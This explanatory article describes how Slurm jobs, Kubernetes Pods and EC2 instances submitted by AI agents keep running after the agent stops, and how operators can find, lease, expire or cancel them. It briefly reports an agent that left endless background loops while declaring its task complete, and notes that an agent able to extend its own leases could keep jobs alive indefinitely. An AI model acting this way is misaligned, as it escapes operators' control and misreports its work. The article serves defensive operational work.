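# Cluster jobs and cloud resources that outlive the AI agent that created them

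## Why stopping an agent does not stop the work it has handed over

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's API (application programming interface, the set of requests a service accepts from other programs). Some agents can use far more computing power than the machine they run on provides. An agent with an account on a research cluster can queue a training job, and one with keys to a cloud account can rent virtual machines.

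When an agent requests a cluster job or a cloud machine, another system does the work. Stopping the agent means stopping the agent process, the running program that calls the language model and carries out its actions. The job or machine normally carries on, because clusters and clouds do not tie work to the program that requested it. The same is true when a person makes the request and then logs out.

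### The path of a request

Suppose an agent needs to fine-tune a model on a cluster that runs Kubernetes, open-source software for running containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines. The agent process sends the Kubernetes API server a request for a Pod, the unit of work that Kubernetes places on a machine. The API server is part of the control plane, which accepts requests for compute, records them and starts the work. According to the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.35, the request then passes through four stages.

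1. **Authentication.** The server examines the token or certificate that came with the request and works out a username from it. If it cannot, it rejects the request.
2. **Authorisation.** The server checks whether a policy allows that user to take that action on that object.
3. **Admission control.** Further modules inspect the contents of the request and can change or refuse it.
4. **Storage.** The server validates the object and writes it to its store.

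The work stops depending on the agent at the fourth stage. The cluster's scheduler then decides when and on which machine the submitted job runs. In Kubernetes, the scheduler watches for new Pods that have no machine assigned and picks a machine for each, so that the Kubernetes software there can run it. It works from the stored object, so the process that sent the request doesn't have to be running.

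Slurm, scheduling software for computing clusters, works similarly. An agent submits a batch script with the command `sbatch`. According to SchedMD's *sbatch* manual page, the command exits as soon as Slurm's central service receives the script and assigns it a job ID. The script may then wait in a queue until machines become available. Slurm runs it on the first of those machines and, by default, writes its output to a file. By then `sbatch` has already exited, whether or not the agent is still running.

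Commercial clouds follow the same order. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service, and the *RunInstances* call launches them. The sample reply on the call's reference page contains an instance identifier and the state "pending", which means AWS has accepted the request but the machine is not ready yet. At this point the agent has only the identifier, which it can use later to check on the machine or terminate it.

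Work can start hours after the control plane records it. Slurm, for example, lets a user set a start time for a job. If an agent submits a job at 10:00 to start at 16:00 and an operator kills the agent at 10:05, the operator will find none of the agent's jobs running on the cluster, but the job will still become eligible to start at 16:00. An agent process can also die after the control plane has stored the record but before the reply arrives. The job then exists, but the agent never received its identifier.

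Sometimes a program called a controller sits between the request and the work. It compares what should exist with what does exist, and creates or deletes things until the two match. For example, an agent can ask for five copies of a service and leave a controller to maintain them. The EC2 reply has a field that identifies a requester that launched instances on the customer's behalf, such as AWS's Auto Scaling service. The creator of a job or resource is therefore the agent process whose request caused it to exist, directly or through other services, even if the agent never asked for that particular machine.

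### How a child process differs

An agent can also start programs on its own machine, and these behave differently. When one process starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent of the second. Linux containers commonly use PID namespaces, which give a group of processes its own numbering and its own first process, called "init". The Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)* describes what happens when a parent process or an init process ends.

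If only the parent process ends, its child keeps running, and init, the first process in the namespace, becomes the new parent (unless another process has registered for the role). Killing the agent process alone can therefore leave its children running. If init ends, the kernel kills every process in the namespace, so ending the whole container normally ends the children too. Shutting down a virtual machine also ends the processes inside it.

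*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on the behaviour of deployed agents, describes an agent that handed over work to processes on its own machine. A person asked it to check its file system for recently modified files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. In one attempt, the agent handed the task to two background scripts, both endless loops, then declared the setup complete and stopped attending to it. The paper also describes an agent that set up a scheduled task to poll for messages indefinitely. Such leftovers are awkward, but an operator who controls the machine can find the processes and end them.

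A Slurm job or a Pod on another machine has no parent process in the agent's container, and the kernel that kills the container's processes has no control over processes on other machines. The remote work continues until it finishes, it reaches a limit, or someone sends the control plane a request to end it.

### Detached work and orphans

Users often want work to continue after its creator has stopped. A researcher may ask an agent to submit a two-day training run on Friday, close the agent and read the results on Monday. This is detached work, which is meant to continue without its creator while someone or something remains responsible for it. An orphan is a job or resource that outlives its creator and that nobody is responsible for.

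The running job can be identical in the two cases. If the researcher knows about the training run and intends to deal with its output, the run is detached work. If the agent submitted it as an experiment that nobody asked for, and did not mention it before it stopped, the same script on the same machine is an orphan. (The Linux manual uses "orphaned" more loosely, for any process whose parent has ended, even though it immediately gains a new one.)

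Responsibility for a job can rest with a service instead of a person. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a permanent service monitors each cluster job and wakes the agent when there is a result, so the agent process can exit in the meantime without orphaning the job.

A job's status can also change while it runs. Detached work becomes an orphan if the only person who knew about it leaves the organisation, or if the monitoring service fails permanently and nobody replaces it. If an operator finds an orphan and decides to keep it, it becomes detached work.

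This makes orphans hard to recognise from the control plane's records. They show that a job exists and what it consumes, but not whether any person or service is still responsible for it. Systems may store little ownership information by default. Kubernetes uses usernames for access control and request logging, but according to its documentation it has no User object and does not store usernames in its API. The `ownerId` in an EC2 response is the AWS account number, and many people and agents may share that account. Labels and audit logs can provide some of the missing information if operators have set them up.

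Control planes do not cancel everything a program requested when that program disappears, because doing so would remove orphans but also destroy the researcher's training run.

### Ending a process, a credential and a resource

An operator who says they shut down an agent could mean that its process has ended, that its credentials no longer work, or that the compute it requested has stopped. Each of these requires a separate action.

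When the agent process ends, it stops making requests, but the control plane receives no instruction to cancel earlier ones. The agent's credentials also remain valid, so any other program that holds a copy can keep using them.

Recent work on agent software recognises part of the problem. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls termination "nontrivial" because an agent may have outstanding tool calls or delegated tokens, and proposes fixed cleanup rules, such as cancelling tool requests in flight, revoking tokens, closing sessions and saving a final audit record. All of these could miss a submitted job, because the call that submitted it has already returned. An agent runtime would also need a rule for whatever completed calls have created. *AgentEvolver* (2026) comes closer by distinguishing between a task that an agent has answered successfully and resources that the system has actually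 released, but its ownership scheme is for processes and calls inside its own runtime.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that an orchestrator, an agent that directs other agents, should signal its sub-agents to shut down when it does. This works for sub-agents that listen for the signal, but an ordinary batch script does not listen for anything from the agent that submitted it. The paper also proposes time limits after which orphaned agents shut themselves down, and caps on the resources a platform will grant. These controls would carry over to cluster jobs more easily, because neither needs the creator to be running. One version of the time limit is a lease, which is permission to run that ends at a set time unless someone renews it.

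Revoking credentials blocks future requests but does not undo those already accepted. A control plane checks a credential when a request arrives, as in the first stage of the Kubernetes path, and a machine that is already running needs no new request to keep running.

AWS's advice on stolen keys suggests that deactivating a key does not stop the machines launched with it. When an EC2 instance has launched unexpectedly, AWS tells customers to deactivate the compromised access key first and then search the account's event history for what the key's user did. A notice on Columbia University's *AWS API Key Compromised* page, apparently copied from AWS, gives separate steps for deleting the key and for deleting resources that the account holder does not recognise.

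Revoking an agent's access may take more than one step. According to the AWS security blog, a long-lived key can be used to create temporary credentials, which expire on their own, though an account holder can invalidate them sooner. A virtual machine may also have credentials separate from the agent's. The `RunInstances` call lets the requester attach a role to the new machine, and programs on the machine can make API calls under that role. Deactivating the agent's key does not remove the role.

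An operator can also block the role. A Cloud Security Alliance article on compromised credentials describes attaching a policy that denies the role all permissions, after which every API call under the role fails, including legitimate ones. This can break an application, and a program that cannot reach its data may exit. But the policy only blocks calls to AWS, so a program that is only computing, or is talking to another service on the internet, can keep running.

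An agent whose credentials no longer work cannot cancel its own jobs, so an operator who trusts the agent may prefer to let it clean up before revoking its credentials. If a key has been stolen or the agent is misbehaving, revoking first is safer because it prevents new launches while the operator looks for existing jobs. Someone else with sufficient permissions then has to do the cleanup.

Compute stops when its work finishes, when a limit or fault stops it, or when the control plane receives an authorised request to end it. If a customer cannot identify and stop the unauthorised activity on a compromised EC2 instance, AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* recommends terminating the instance. Terminating it does not stop the agent, which can request another machine if its process is still running and its credentials still work.

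### What an orphan can do

The most obvious consequence is cost. Slurm charges a job's resource use to an account, and a cloud provider bills the customer for machines whether or not anyone reads their output. The amount depends on how much the agent requested. A single `RunInstances` call can request as many machines as the account's quota allows, and AWS's advice on large launches uses 500 instances as its example.

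An orphaned job or cloud resource can also hold hardware that others are waiting for. This matters most for accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that train and run AI models. A forgotten job with an exclusive allocation of GPUs keeps them from other users even if its program has stalled. When few GPUs are free, one such job may delay a whole research group.

Some orphaned resources, such as EC2 instances, can keep carrying out tasks. An instance has a network interface, can run its creator's commands at launch, and can hold a role with permission to read or change data. If an agent set one up to copy files or contact outside servers, the instance can keep doing so after the agent has stopped, with no one reviewing what it does.

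Finally, an orphan can lead to more work. Some of this work may already be queued when the agent stops, because Slurm lets a user submit an array of many similar jobs with one command or make a job wait until another has ended. A running program can also make new requests if it has credentials that allow them. An operator who cancels only the jobs visible at shutdown may miss both kinds of work.

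### Kinds of evidence

Product documentation is the best source on what a scheduler or cloud is designed to do after a submitter disappears, and on which details its records contain. But a particular site may have changed the defaults, and a manual doesn't show how often orphans occur. Distributed-systems theory covers the more general question of what any system can determine about a remote process that has stopped responding, and what it can safely do about it.

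Experiments can show whether a particular model, with particular tools and instructions, tracks and cancels the jobs it submits, but the results may not transfer to another model or cluster. Case reports show that agents have created compute resources in real use, and what happened next. They over-represent incidents that someone noticed, often through a bill or a security alert, so they cannot show how often such incidents occur.

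Operators who run cleanup programs can report how many abandoned resources they found and how many they deleted by mistake. These figures may combine resources left by people with those left by agents, unless the operator recorded each resource's creator when it was requested.

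## What distributed-systems theory says about orphaned work

Computer scientists were studying orphans by the early 1980s, in work on remote procedure calls. In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine runs a procedure on another and waits for the result. If the calling machine crashes, the procedure can keep running as an orphan, with nothing left to receive its result. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, set out four remedies: extermination, reincarnation, gentle reincarnation and expiration.

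Nelson defines an orphan as a remote call with an ancestor on a crashed machine, where an ancestor is any call further up the chain. Suppose machine A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D. If B crashes, the calls running on C and D become orphans, although C and D are working normally. The definition doesn't depend on who is responsible for the work, so a training run whose results a researcher intends to collect would count as an orphan if the agent's machine crashed. This definition suited remote procedure calls, where the caller always waits for the result and the work has no other use.

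A crashed caller also creates a risk of duplicate work. When a single computer restarts, everything it was running has stopped, so it can safely repeat an interrupted call. In a distributed system, the original call may still be running on another machine and can interfere with the repeated one. Nelson wanted the original call to end before the caller tried again. An agent that restarts and resubmits a training job can cause the same problem if the original job is still writing to the same files.

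### Nelson's four remedies

Extermination means finding and killing orphans after a crash. Each machine keeps two lists in stable storage, which survives crashes: the machines it has called and the machines that have called it.

1. The restarted machine sends a kill request to every machine it had called.
2. Each of those machines aborts its work for the crashed machine, and sends kill requests to any machines it had called as part of that work.
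3. The restarted machine notifies its own callers that it crashed, in case they are still waiting.
4. It returns to normal operation.

The lists contain machines, not individual calls, so a machine usually writes to stable storage only the first time it calls another. It must add the entry before it sends the call, because a missing entry can leave an orphan undetected. An outdated entry only causes an unnecessary kill request. An agent could likewise record a cluster job's name and destination before submitting it, so that another program can find the job even if the agent crashes before the control plane replies.

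Extermination fails when a machine in the chain is down or the network has split. The kill request cannot get through, so recovery waits indefinitely. Extermination also has to be started by something, which in Nelson's design is either the restarted machine or a caller that gives up on a call. An agent that an operator has shut down for good will neither restart nor give up on a call, so someone else would need its list of the work it started.

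Nelson proposed reincarnation for cases where extermination fails. It divides time into numbered epochs. A machine that cannot reach its orphans declares a new epoch, aborts all the work it is doing for other machines, and attaches the new number to every message it sends. Any machine that receives a higher number than its own adopts that number and does the same. Each machine has to store only the current epoch and its list of callers. But a machine cannot identify which calls trace back to the crashed machine, so it aborts healthy work along with the orphans. An orphan keeps running if its machine has not received a message from the new epoch. Nelson accepted this because the orphan would still end before new work from the same caller could start on that machine.

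Gentle reincarnation adds a check before killing remote work. When a machine learns of a new epoch, it contacts the callers of all the remote work it is doing, and each caller checks with its own callers in turn. The machine aborts a call only if the caller does not respond, so a caller that is running but unreachable loses its work. One failure also eventually makes every machine in the system check its callers, which Nelson judged would create too much traffic in systems with thousands or millions of machines.

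In one of Nelson's examples, with eight machines and eleven remote calls, one machine crashes and stays down, leaving five orphans. Ordinary reincarnation kills the orphans and five healthy calls unrelated to the crashed machine. Gentle reincarnation kills only the orphans, but three machines with no orphans still have to check their callers.

Expiration gives each remote call a time limit, which also applies to every further call made on its behalf. A program on each machine runs at intervals and aborts anything past its limit. This needs no kill requests, so it works even when the caller never returns or the network has split. Slurm job time limits work similarly. Each machine must store the limits, and the machines' clocks must agree to within a known error. Before repeating its calls, a restarted machine waits for two expiration intervals plus the maximum clock error. The first interval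 lets the limits pass, and the second gives every machine time to run its check.

Expiration can kill work that is merely slow, so Nelson recommended setting long time limits, trying extermination first, and using expiration as the fallback.

Nelson also mentions alternatives closer to what an operator of agents might use. In one, every call has a unique identifier, which all work done for that call inherits. After a crash, the restarted machine broadcasts the identifiers of its unfinished calls, and every other machine aborts the matching work. A run identifier on cluster jobs would allow the same kind of search, as long as every program in the chain passes it on.

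Another alternative is adoption, in which the orphan finishes and the restarted caller collects its result. Nelson rejected this because the caller would have to save its state before each call. A simple remote call on Nelson's machines took between 149 and 800 microseconds, so saving the state would have taken far longer than the call. For a training job that runs for two days, that extra time is trivial, and adoption is often the better choice if someone still wants the result.

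Nelson implemented none of the four remedies. *Rajdoot* (Panzieri and Shrivastava, 1988) later described a remote procedure call system that detects and kills orphans, and reported performance figures for it.

### Orphan detection in Argus

Argus was a programming language and system from MIT for applications that keep data on several machines. Argus programs group operations into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. A transaction can contain smaller ones running on other machines. If the outer transaction aborts while an inner one is still running, the inner one becomes an orphan, even if no machine has crashed. Goree's *Internal Consistency of a Distributed Transaction System with Orphan Detection* therefore treats orphans as descendants of aborted transactions.

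Argus always discards an orphan's changes, because the orphan's transaction can never complete. The designers were more concerned about what an orphan might read. Suppose one account holds £100 and another, on a different machine, holds £50. A transaction reads the £100 and then starts work on the second machine. The first machine crashes and restarts, and a new transaction moves £30 from the first account to the second. If the orphaned work on the second machine now reads £80, it calculates a total of £180, although the two accounts only ever held £150. A program that receives impossible data like this may behave erratically.

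Walker's *Orphan Detection in the Argus System* describes an algorithm that prevents this by attaching information about orphans to messages machines already send each other. The receiving machine uses this information to kill any orphans before it acts on the rest of the message. In the example, the transaction that moves the £30 has been in contact with the restarted machine, so its message to the second machine includes information about the crash. The second machine kills the orphan before the balance changes to £80. The algorithm never kills healthy work by mistake, which none of Nelson's fallbacks can guarantee.

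*Performance Measurement of Orphan Detection in the Argus System* calls the original algorithm impractical because it attaches an unreasonable amount of data to messages. The thesis added deadlines to the algorithm as an optimisation.

In 1992 Maurice Herlihy, Nancy Lynch, Michael Merritt and William Weihl published correctness proofs for the Argus algorithm and for another from Carnegie Mellon University. They showed that under either algorithm an orphan sees only data that it could also have seen if it were not an orphan. When either algorithm is combined with any correct method of keeping simultaneous transactions from interfering, every computation, including an orphan, sees consistent data. The proofs use a standard called serial correctness, under which each transaction sees what it could have seen if transactions had run one at a time. *Serialization Graph Construction for Nested Transactions*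 (Fekete, Lynch and Weihl, 1990) applies the same standard to transactions in general.

The guarantee covers only what orphans read, not how long they run, so an orphan that receives no messages can continue indefinitely without violating it. For example, an orphaned training job with its own copy of a dataset could occupy eight GPUs for a month while reading only consistent data. The guarantee also does not cover actions outside the transaction system, such as sending an email or renting a machine.

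### Leases

A lease limits how long an orphan can run. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for a different purpose, to keep copies of files consistent. In their system, workstations keep local copies of files from a shared server. Before the server lets one workstation change a file, it has to make sure that no other workstation is still using an old copy. Without leases, the server could wait forever for a response from a workstation that has crashed.

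Gray and Cheriton solved this by giving each workstation the right to use its copy for a fixed term, which it can renew by contacting the server. When another workstation wants to change the file, the server either gets the holder's permission or waits for the term to end, so a crashed holder can delay the change only until its term ends. Shorter terms reduce this delay but require more renewals, and *Leases* argues that terms of about 10 seconds are efficient. The method relies on clocks that agree closely.

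Crashes and lost messages therefore slow the system but do not make it incorrect. Gray and Cheriton exclude "Byzantine" failures, in which a machine behaves arbitrarily, for example by continuing to use a file after its lease has ended. That exclusion is harder to accept for a job that an AI agent wrote. When the lease on a job ends, some program still has to stop the job. If that program runs on the same machine and the job has permission to disable it, the lease may have no effect. It is safer to have the control plane stop the job, although the control plane cannot reach a machine that has lost its network connection.

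### A worked example

Suppose an agent submits a job with a 10-minute lease and renews the lease every 2 minutes, resetting it to 10 minutes. Once the lease expires, the system takes up to 30 seconds to kill the job.

The lease has 10 minutes left if the agent dies immediately after a renewal, and about 8 minutes left if it dies just before the next one is due. With the kill delay, the job ends roughly 8 to 10.5 minutes after the agent dies. In general, the shortest time is the lease length minus the renewal interval, and the longest is the lease length plus the kill delay.

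The system cannot distinguish a dead agent from one that has lost its network connection, so a long enough outage also kills healthy work. If the agent keeps trying to reconnect and renews the lease as soon as it succeeds, the job survives any outage shorter than 8 minutes and loses its lease in any outage longer than 10 minutes. For outages of 8 to 10 minutes, the outcome depends on when the agent last renewed the lease.

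An agent that tries to renew its lease only at fixed 2-minute intervals is more vulnerable. A connection break of just over 6 minutes can cover the attempts due 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes after the last successful renewal, and the next attempt comes at 10 minutes, just as the lease ends. Retrying as soon as the connection returns avoids this and adds almost no overhead.

Changing the lease length moves both results in the same direction. The figures below assume a kill delay of up to 30 seconds and an agent that keeps trying to reconnect.

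| Lease | Renewal interval | Time until an orphan ends | Shortest break that can kill healthy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 48 seconds to 1.5 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 to 10.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 96 to 120.5 minutes | 96 minutes |

The right lease length depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A short lease is reasonable for a job that saves its progress every few minutes, because little is lost if the system kills it wrongly, but a job that would lose two days of work needs a longer one.

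### Who should renew the lease

So far, the agent process has renewed the lease itself. This works for jobs that should end with the agent, but it makes detached work impossible. If a researcher closes the agent at 17:00 on Friday, a two-day training run will end by about 17:10. A hung agent process can cause the opposite problem, because part of the program may keep renewing leases in the background after the agent has stopped doing anything useful.

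A separate supervisor avoids both problems. It is a small program that keeps running after the agent stops and renews a job's lease as long as its records list someone as responsible for the job. In the researcher's case, the agent would register the training run with the supervisor, giving the researcher's name and an end time of Monday evening. The agent could then exit on Friday. If the researcher did not extend the end time, the supervisor would stop renewing the lease on Monday evening and the job would end about 10 minutes later. The permanent service in *Diamond Agent*, which monitors cluster jobs while the agent is not running, could serve as the supervisor.

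A supervisor that renews every lease automatically will keep orphans running forever, so it needs a condition for stopping. The operator also has to decide who can change the end date. An agent that can change it can keep its own jobs running indefinitely, so an operator who does not trust the agent should reserve extensions for people or for a service the agent cannot control.

A supervisor also concentrates the risk of failure. If it goes down for longer than the lease allows, every job it supervises may lose its lease at about the same time. A backup supervisor or a longer lease reduces this risk.

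Jobs that start other jobs need another rule, because the original job could end on time while the jobs it started keep running. In Nelson's expiration scheme, further calls inherit the original time limit. New jobs could similarly inherit the lease of the job that started them.

### Deciding whether anything needs a resource

Leases depend on someone repeatedly confirming that a job is still needed. Another approach is to infer whether it is needed from references, which are recorded links from one resource to another. Programming languages use this approach to reclaim memory that a program no longer needs, a process called garbage collection. The two main methods are reference counting and mark-and-sweep.

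Reference counting stores with each resource a count of how many things are using it. The count goes up by one when a use begins and down by one when it ends, and the system deletes the resource when the count reaches zero. If two virtual machines share a disk, for example, the count is two, and the system deletes the disk after both have released it. The method is quick and doesn't require information about the whole system.

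Reference counting, which deletes a resource when its count of users reaches zero, is fragile when machines crash or messages are lost or repeated. If a machine crashes without releasing a disk, the count stays too high and the disk remains. If a release message arrives twice, the count drops too far, and the system may delete a disk that is still in use. Storing a list of users instead of a number helps with both errors, because a repeated message has no further effect and a checking program can remove crashed machines from the list.

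Reference counting also fails when resources refer to each other. Suppose a group of machines refers to a load balancer, which distributes requests among them, and the load balancer refers back to the group. Each has a count of at least one, so the system keeps both even if nothing else uses them.

Mark-and-sweep starts from a set of roots, which are things the system treats as needed. It follows every reference from the roots, marks whatever it reaches, and then deletes everything else. It would delete both the load balancer and its machines, because no path leads to them from a root.

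This method is safe only if the collector has a complete view of resources and references. If a program finds a database through an address in a private configuration file, the collector may not see the reference and could delete the database. The same can happen if one region of a cloud fails to return its list of resources, or if a new reference appears during the scan. Collectors that run alongside working programs need extra rules to catch these new references. A cautious cleanup program would delete nothing if any part of its scan failed.

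Kubernetes garbage collection relies on recorded links between objects, and cleanup sweeps often rely on tags, but both also depend on what operators treat as a root. The software that runs an ordinary program can identify the program's roots, which include the variables currently in use. In a cluster, the natural roots are the people and services responsible for work, and the control plane may have no list of them.

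Running machines are poor roots for garbage collection because some of them may be orphans. Unlike unused memory, an orphaned virtual machine can go on using disks and creating new resources, each with a genuine reference from a running machine. A sweep that treated every running machine as needed would keep these orphans and everything they had created.

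## How Slurm treats a job whose submitter has stopped

Slurm's three main commands for starting work, `sbatch`, `srun` and `salloc`, differ in how closely they tie a job to the process that submitted it. SchedMD's manual describes how each command is designed to behave, but not how a particular site runs Slurm, because administrators choose many of the relevant settings in the `slurm.conf` file, including how long a cancelled job has to shut down and whether jobs restart after a fault.

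### Three ways to submit work

Jobs submitted with `sbatch` depend least on their submitter. The command exits once Slurm accepts the script, so it is usually no longer running when an operator kills the agent. The `--wait` option keeps `sbatch` running until the job ends, but SchedMD describes it only as delaying the command's exit and doesn't suggest that killing the command would cancel the job.

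By default, `sbatch` copies the user's environment variables into the job. If an agent keeps an API key in one of them, the job gets a copy and can keep using it after the agent has stopped.

`srun` starts the tasks of a parallel program and keeps running while they do. If it has no machines to run them on, it requests some first. According to SchedMD's *srun* page, it forwards most signals it receives to its tasks. A signal is a short message from the operating system to a process, such as SIGTERM, which is a request to end. An agent runtime that sends SIGTERM to its `srun` processes as it shuts down should therefore end the remote tasks too.

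An operator may instead use SIGKILL, which ends a process immediately, so an `srun` process killed this way cannot forward any signal to its tasks. SchedMD's section on signals does not cover this case, so the operator should check the queue and cancel the job by its ID. If only the agent process dies, `srun` can keep running under a new parent process, and its tasks can keep running too.

`salloc` reserves machines, runs a command (by default a shell), and releases the machines when the command ends. According to SchedMD's *salloc* page, most signals make `salloc` withdraw its request and exit if the request is still in the queue. Once the command is running, `salloc` ignores most signals and keeps the machines until the command ends, but it passes SIGTERM on to the command.

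The main exception is SIGHUP, which a process usually receives when its terminal closes. When `salloc` receives it, it releases the machines without waiting for the command. According to a note in Slurm's source code, *Change salloc back to ignoring signals when the command is running*, this should prevent users from leaving allocations behind when they log out ungracefully. An agent running as a background service may have no terminal, so it may not have this protection.

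### How work continues and multiplies

A single `sbatch` command can submit a job array, a set of jobs with identical parameters and different index numbers. The option `--array=0-15%4` creates 16 tasks and lets at most four run at once. Slurm starts the later tasks as earlier ones finish, without further requests from the agent. Each site sets its own maximum array size.

Jobs can also wait for other jobs, so an agent can submit a chain in advance, for example to prepare data, train a model and then evaluate it. The jobs in a chain can belong to different users, so a colleague's job may be waiting for one that an agent left behind.

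Slurm can put an eligible job back in the queue after a machine fails, when a higher-priority job displaces it, or at an administrator's request. The script then restarts from the beginning under the same job ID. Users can allow or forbid requeueing for each job, and the site sets the default. A site can also requeue some failed jobs even when the user has forbidden it.

A batch script can call `sbatch` if the site lets its compute machines submit jobs. A script that submits a new copy of itself before it ends can continue indefinitely, and cancelling one copy does not stop the chain if the next is already in the queue. SchedMD warns against calling `sbatch` in loops because too many calls at once can overload Slurm's central service and lock out other users.

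`scrontab` submits jobs on a recurring schedule, like the Unix tool `cron`. An agent may have no jobs in the queue when an operator checks but still have an entry that will submit one that night. The operator therefore needs to check the user's `scrontab` entries as well as the queue.

### Time limits

Slurm groups machines into partitions, each with its own limits. A user can request a run time with `--time`, and a job submitted without one gets the partition's default. If the request exceeds the partition's limit, the job stays in the queue, possibly indefinitely. When a running job reaches its limit, Slurm sends SIGTERM to its tasks, waits for the site's `KillWait` period, and then sends SIGKILL. A site can let jobs run past their limits by setting `OverTimeLimit`.

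A job's time limit covers only the time it spends running. A job with a 48-hour limit could wait in the queue for a week after its agent stopped and then run for two days.

The `--deadline` option also covers waiting time. Slurm removes a job that can no longer finish by its deadline. For example, Slurm removes a job with a 48-hour limit and a deadline of 18:00 on Monday if it has not started by 18:00 on Saturday. Jobs have no deadline by default, so the agent has to request one.

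A time limit applies to each job separately, so a chain of jobs that each submit the next can run for months even if every job has a 24-hour limit. A requeued job starts its script again, so its total running time can probably exceed its limit too.

Some jobs have no time limit. A user can request this by setting `--time` to zero, and a partition may have neither a default nor a maximum limit. SchedMD mentions such partitions in its description of deadlines, which requires their jobs to set a time limit in order to use a deadline. An orphaned job with no limit that is stuck in a loop may hold its GPUs until the next maintenance shutdown.

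The partition's maximum run time is a more dependable bound than the time limit an agent chooses. Xie and colleagues observe that users tend to request more resources than they need so that their jobs don't fail after a long wait. An agent has the same incentive to request a long run time.

### An agent killed with two jobs pending

Suppose an agent submits an array of 16 training tasks at 10:00. Each task uses one GPU and has a four-hour limit, and at most four can run at once. Slurm gives the array the ID 5001. The agent then submits job 5002 to compare the results. This job uses one GPU and has a two-hour limit. The option `--dependency=afterok:5001` lets it start only if the whole array succeeds. An operator kills the agent at 10:05, while both jobs are pending.

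Killing the agent does not change Slurm's queue. If four GPUs become free at 18:00, the first four tasks start. If every task succeeds in just under four hours and the GPUs stay available, the array finishes at about 10:00 the next day. Job 5002 can then start and run until noon, almost 26 hours after the operator killed the agent. Together the jobs use up to 66 GPU-hours.

The agent might have planned to read the first four results and cancel the other tasks if the results were poor. Because the agent has stopped, all 16 tasks run anyway. Slurm sends no email about jobs by default, so the researcher may not find out until the GPU-hours appear on their account.

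If one training task fails, job 5002 will never run, even if the task later returns to the queue and succeeds. By default, job 5002 stays in the queue with the reason `DependencyNeverSatisfied` until someone removes it, but it uses no GPUs there. A site can configure Slurm to cancel such jobs automatically, and a user can request this for a single job.

### Cancelling jobs and their successors

The operator can cancel the array with `scancel 5001`. SchedMD's *scancel* page sets out what happens to a running job:

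1. Slurm sends SIGCONT, which wakes any paused processes.
2. It sends SIGTERM, which asks them to end.
3. It waits for the `KillWait` period so that they can save their work and clean up.
4. It sends SIGKILL to any that are still running.

Plain `scancel` is the right command even when an operator needs to stop a job urgently. `scancel --signal=KILL` kills the job's active steps (the sets of tasks it has launched) without cancelling the job itself, so the job keeps its machines.

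Cancelling a job can also allow the next one to start. The outcome depends on the type of dependency the agent chose.

| Dependency | When the waiting job can start | If someone cancels the earlier job |
|---|---|---|
| `afterok` | The earlier job succeeds | The waiting job never runs |
| `afterany` | The earlier job ends for any reason | The waiting job can start |
| `after` | The earlier job starts or someone cancels it, plus any delay the user set | The waiting job can start after the delay |
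| `afternotok` | The earlier job fails | Unclear, because SchedMD's examples of failure do not mention cancellation |
| `singleton` | All of the user's earlier jobs with the same name have ended | The waiting job can start if no others remain |

In the example, cancelling the array prevents job 5002 from ever running. With `afterany`, the default dependency type, cancelling the array would have let job 5002 start. It is safer to cancel the waiting jobs first, then the running ones, and then check the queue again in case a running job submitted another job in the meantime.

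An operator who does not have the job IDs can select jobs to cancel by user, name, partition or state. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a researcher's laptop and submits jobs with ordinary `sbatch` commands under the researcher's own account. Selecting only by that username would also cancel jobs the researcher submitted by hand. If the agent gives all its jobs a distinctive name, the operator can select by both user and name. The name must match exactly, including case.

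By default, only a job's owner and the root user can cancel it. Sites that use Slurm's accounting database can also let operators, administrators and account coordinators cancel jobs. Some sites require the `--cron` option to cancel a job that came from `scrontab`.

Some processes can keep running after `scancel`. Certain parallel programs start their tasks over SSH, a tool for running commands on other machines, instead of through Slurm. SchedMD says Slurm can't monitor or control these tasks. It advises sites to remove them with a cleanup script when the job releases its machines, or to use the `pam_slurm_adopt` module. Without either, a process could outlive both the agent and the job.

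### Expired tokens and closed accounts

An agent may reach a cluster through a login session or an API token that expires. In the *ASCEND* system, the researcher logs in once with a password and a second factor, and the agent can reuse the connection for eight hours. Liu and colleagues did not measure what happens when the connection expires. As with revoked credentials, the jobs should continue, but the agent cannot check or cancel them until the researcher logs in again.

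A job should keep running after its submitter's API token expires. SchedMD's pages on submitting and cancelling jobs list several ways a job can end early, including time limits, machine failures and cancellation, but not token expiry. A job can still fail if its own program needs the token, for example to download data.

The effect of closing a user's account is less predictable because it depends on what the computing centre does. Blocking logins prevents new sessions but does not send Slurm a cancellation request. Deleting the user from the cluster's machines may prevent pending jobs from starting, since Slurm has to run them as that user. The manual pages for `sbatch` and `scancel` give no general rule for closed accounts. A centre that wants the jobs to stop should cancel them explicitly, ideally after blocking new submissions.

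### Computing centres' rules on agents

Most clusters have login nodes, shared machines where users edit files and submit jobs. An agent running on one can slow it down for everyone else. Xie and colleagues report that some centres have restricted agents on login nodes, and cite a notice from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC).

The notice, last updated in July 2026, requires users to run all AI-assisted workloads on compute nodes, the machines that Slurm allocates to jobs. It suggests reserving a compute node for an interactive session, then connecting the AI tool to it. If the agent runs inside that session, its process ends when the session does, but any separate batch jobs it has submitted do not.

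TACC also holds users responsible for every process they start, including those started through agents, and charges the computing time to their allocation. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* page states the same policy and treats an agent's commands as if the user had typed them. These rules give a centre someone to contact and charge for a leftover job, but they don't ensure that the account holder knows the job exists.

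Centres disagree about how much an agent may do alone. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits agents from submitting or operating jobs without the user's explicit approval, and bans unattended agents that control cluster resources. The university's fuller *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* adds that safeguards written only into an agent's prompt do not count as human oversight. Purdue RCAC is more permissive, and its *Agentic AI* page explains how to run agents on its login nodes or on the user's own machine.

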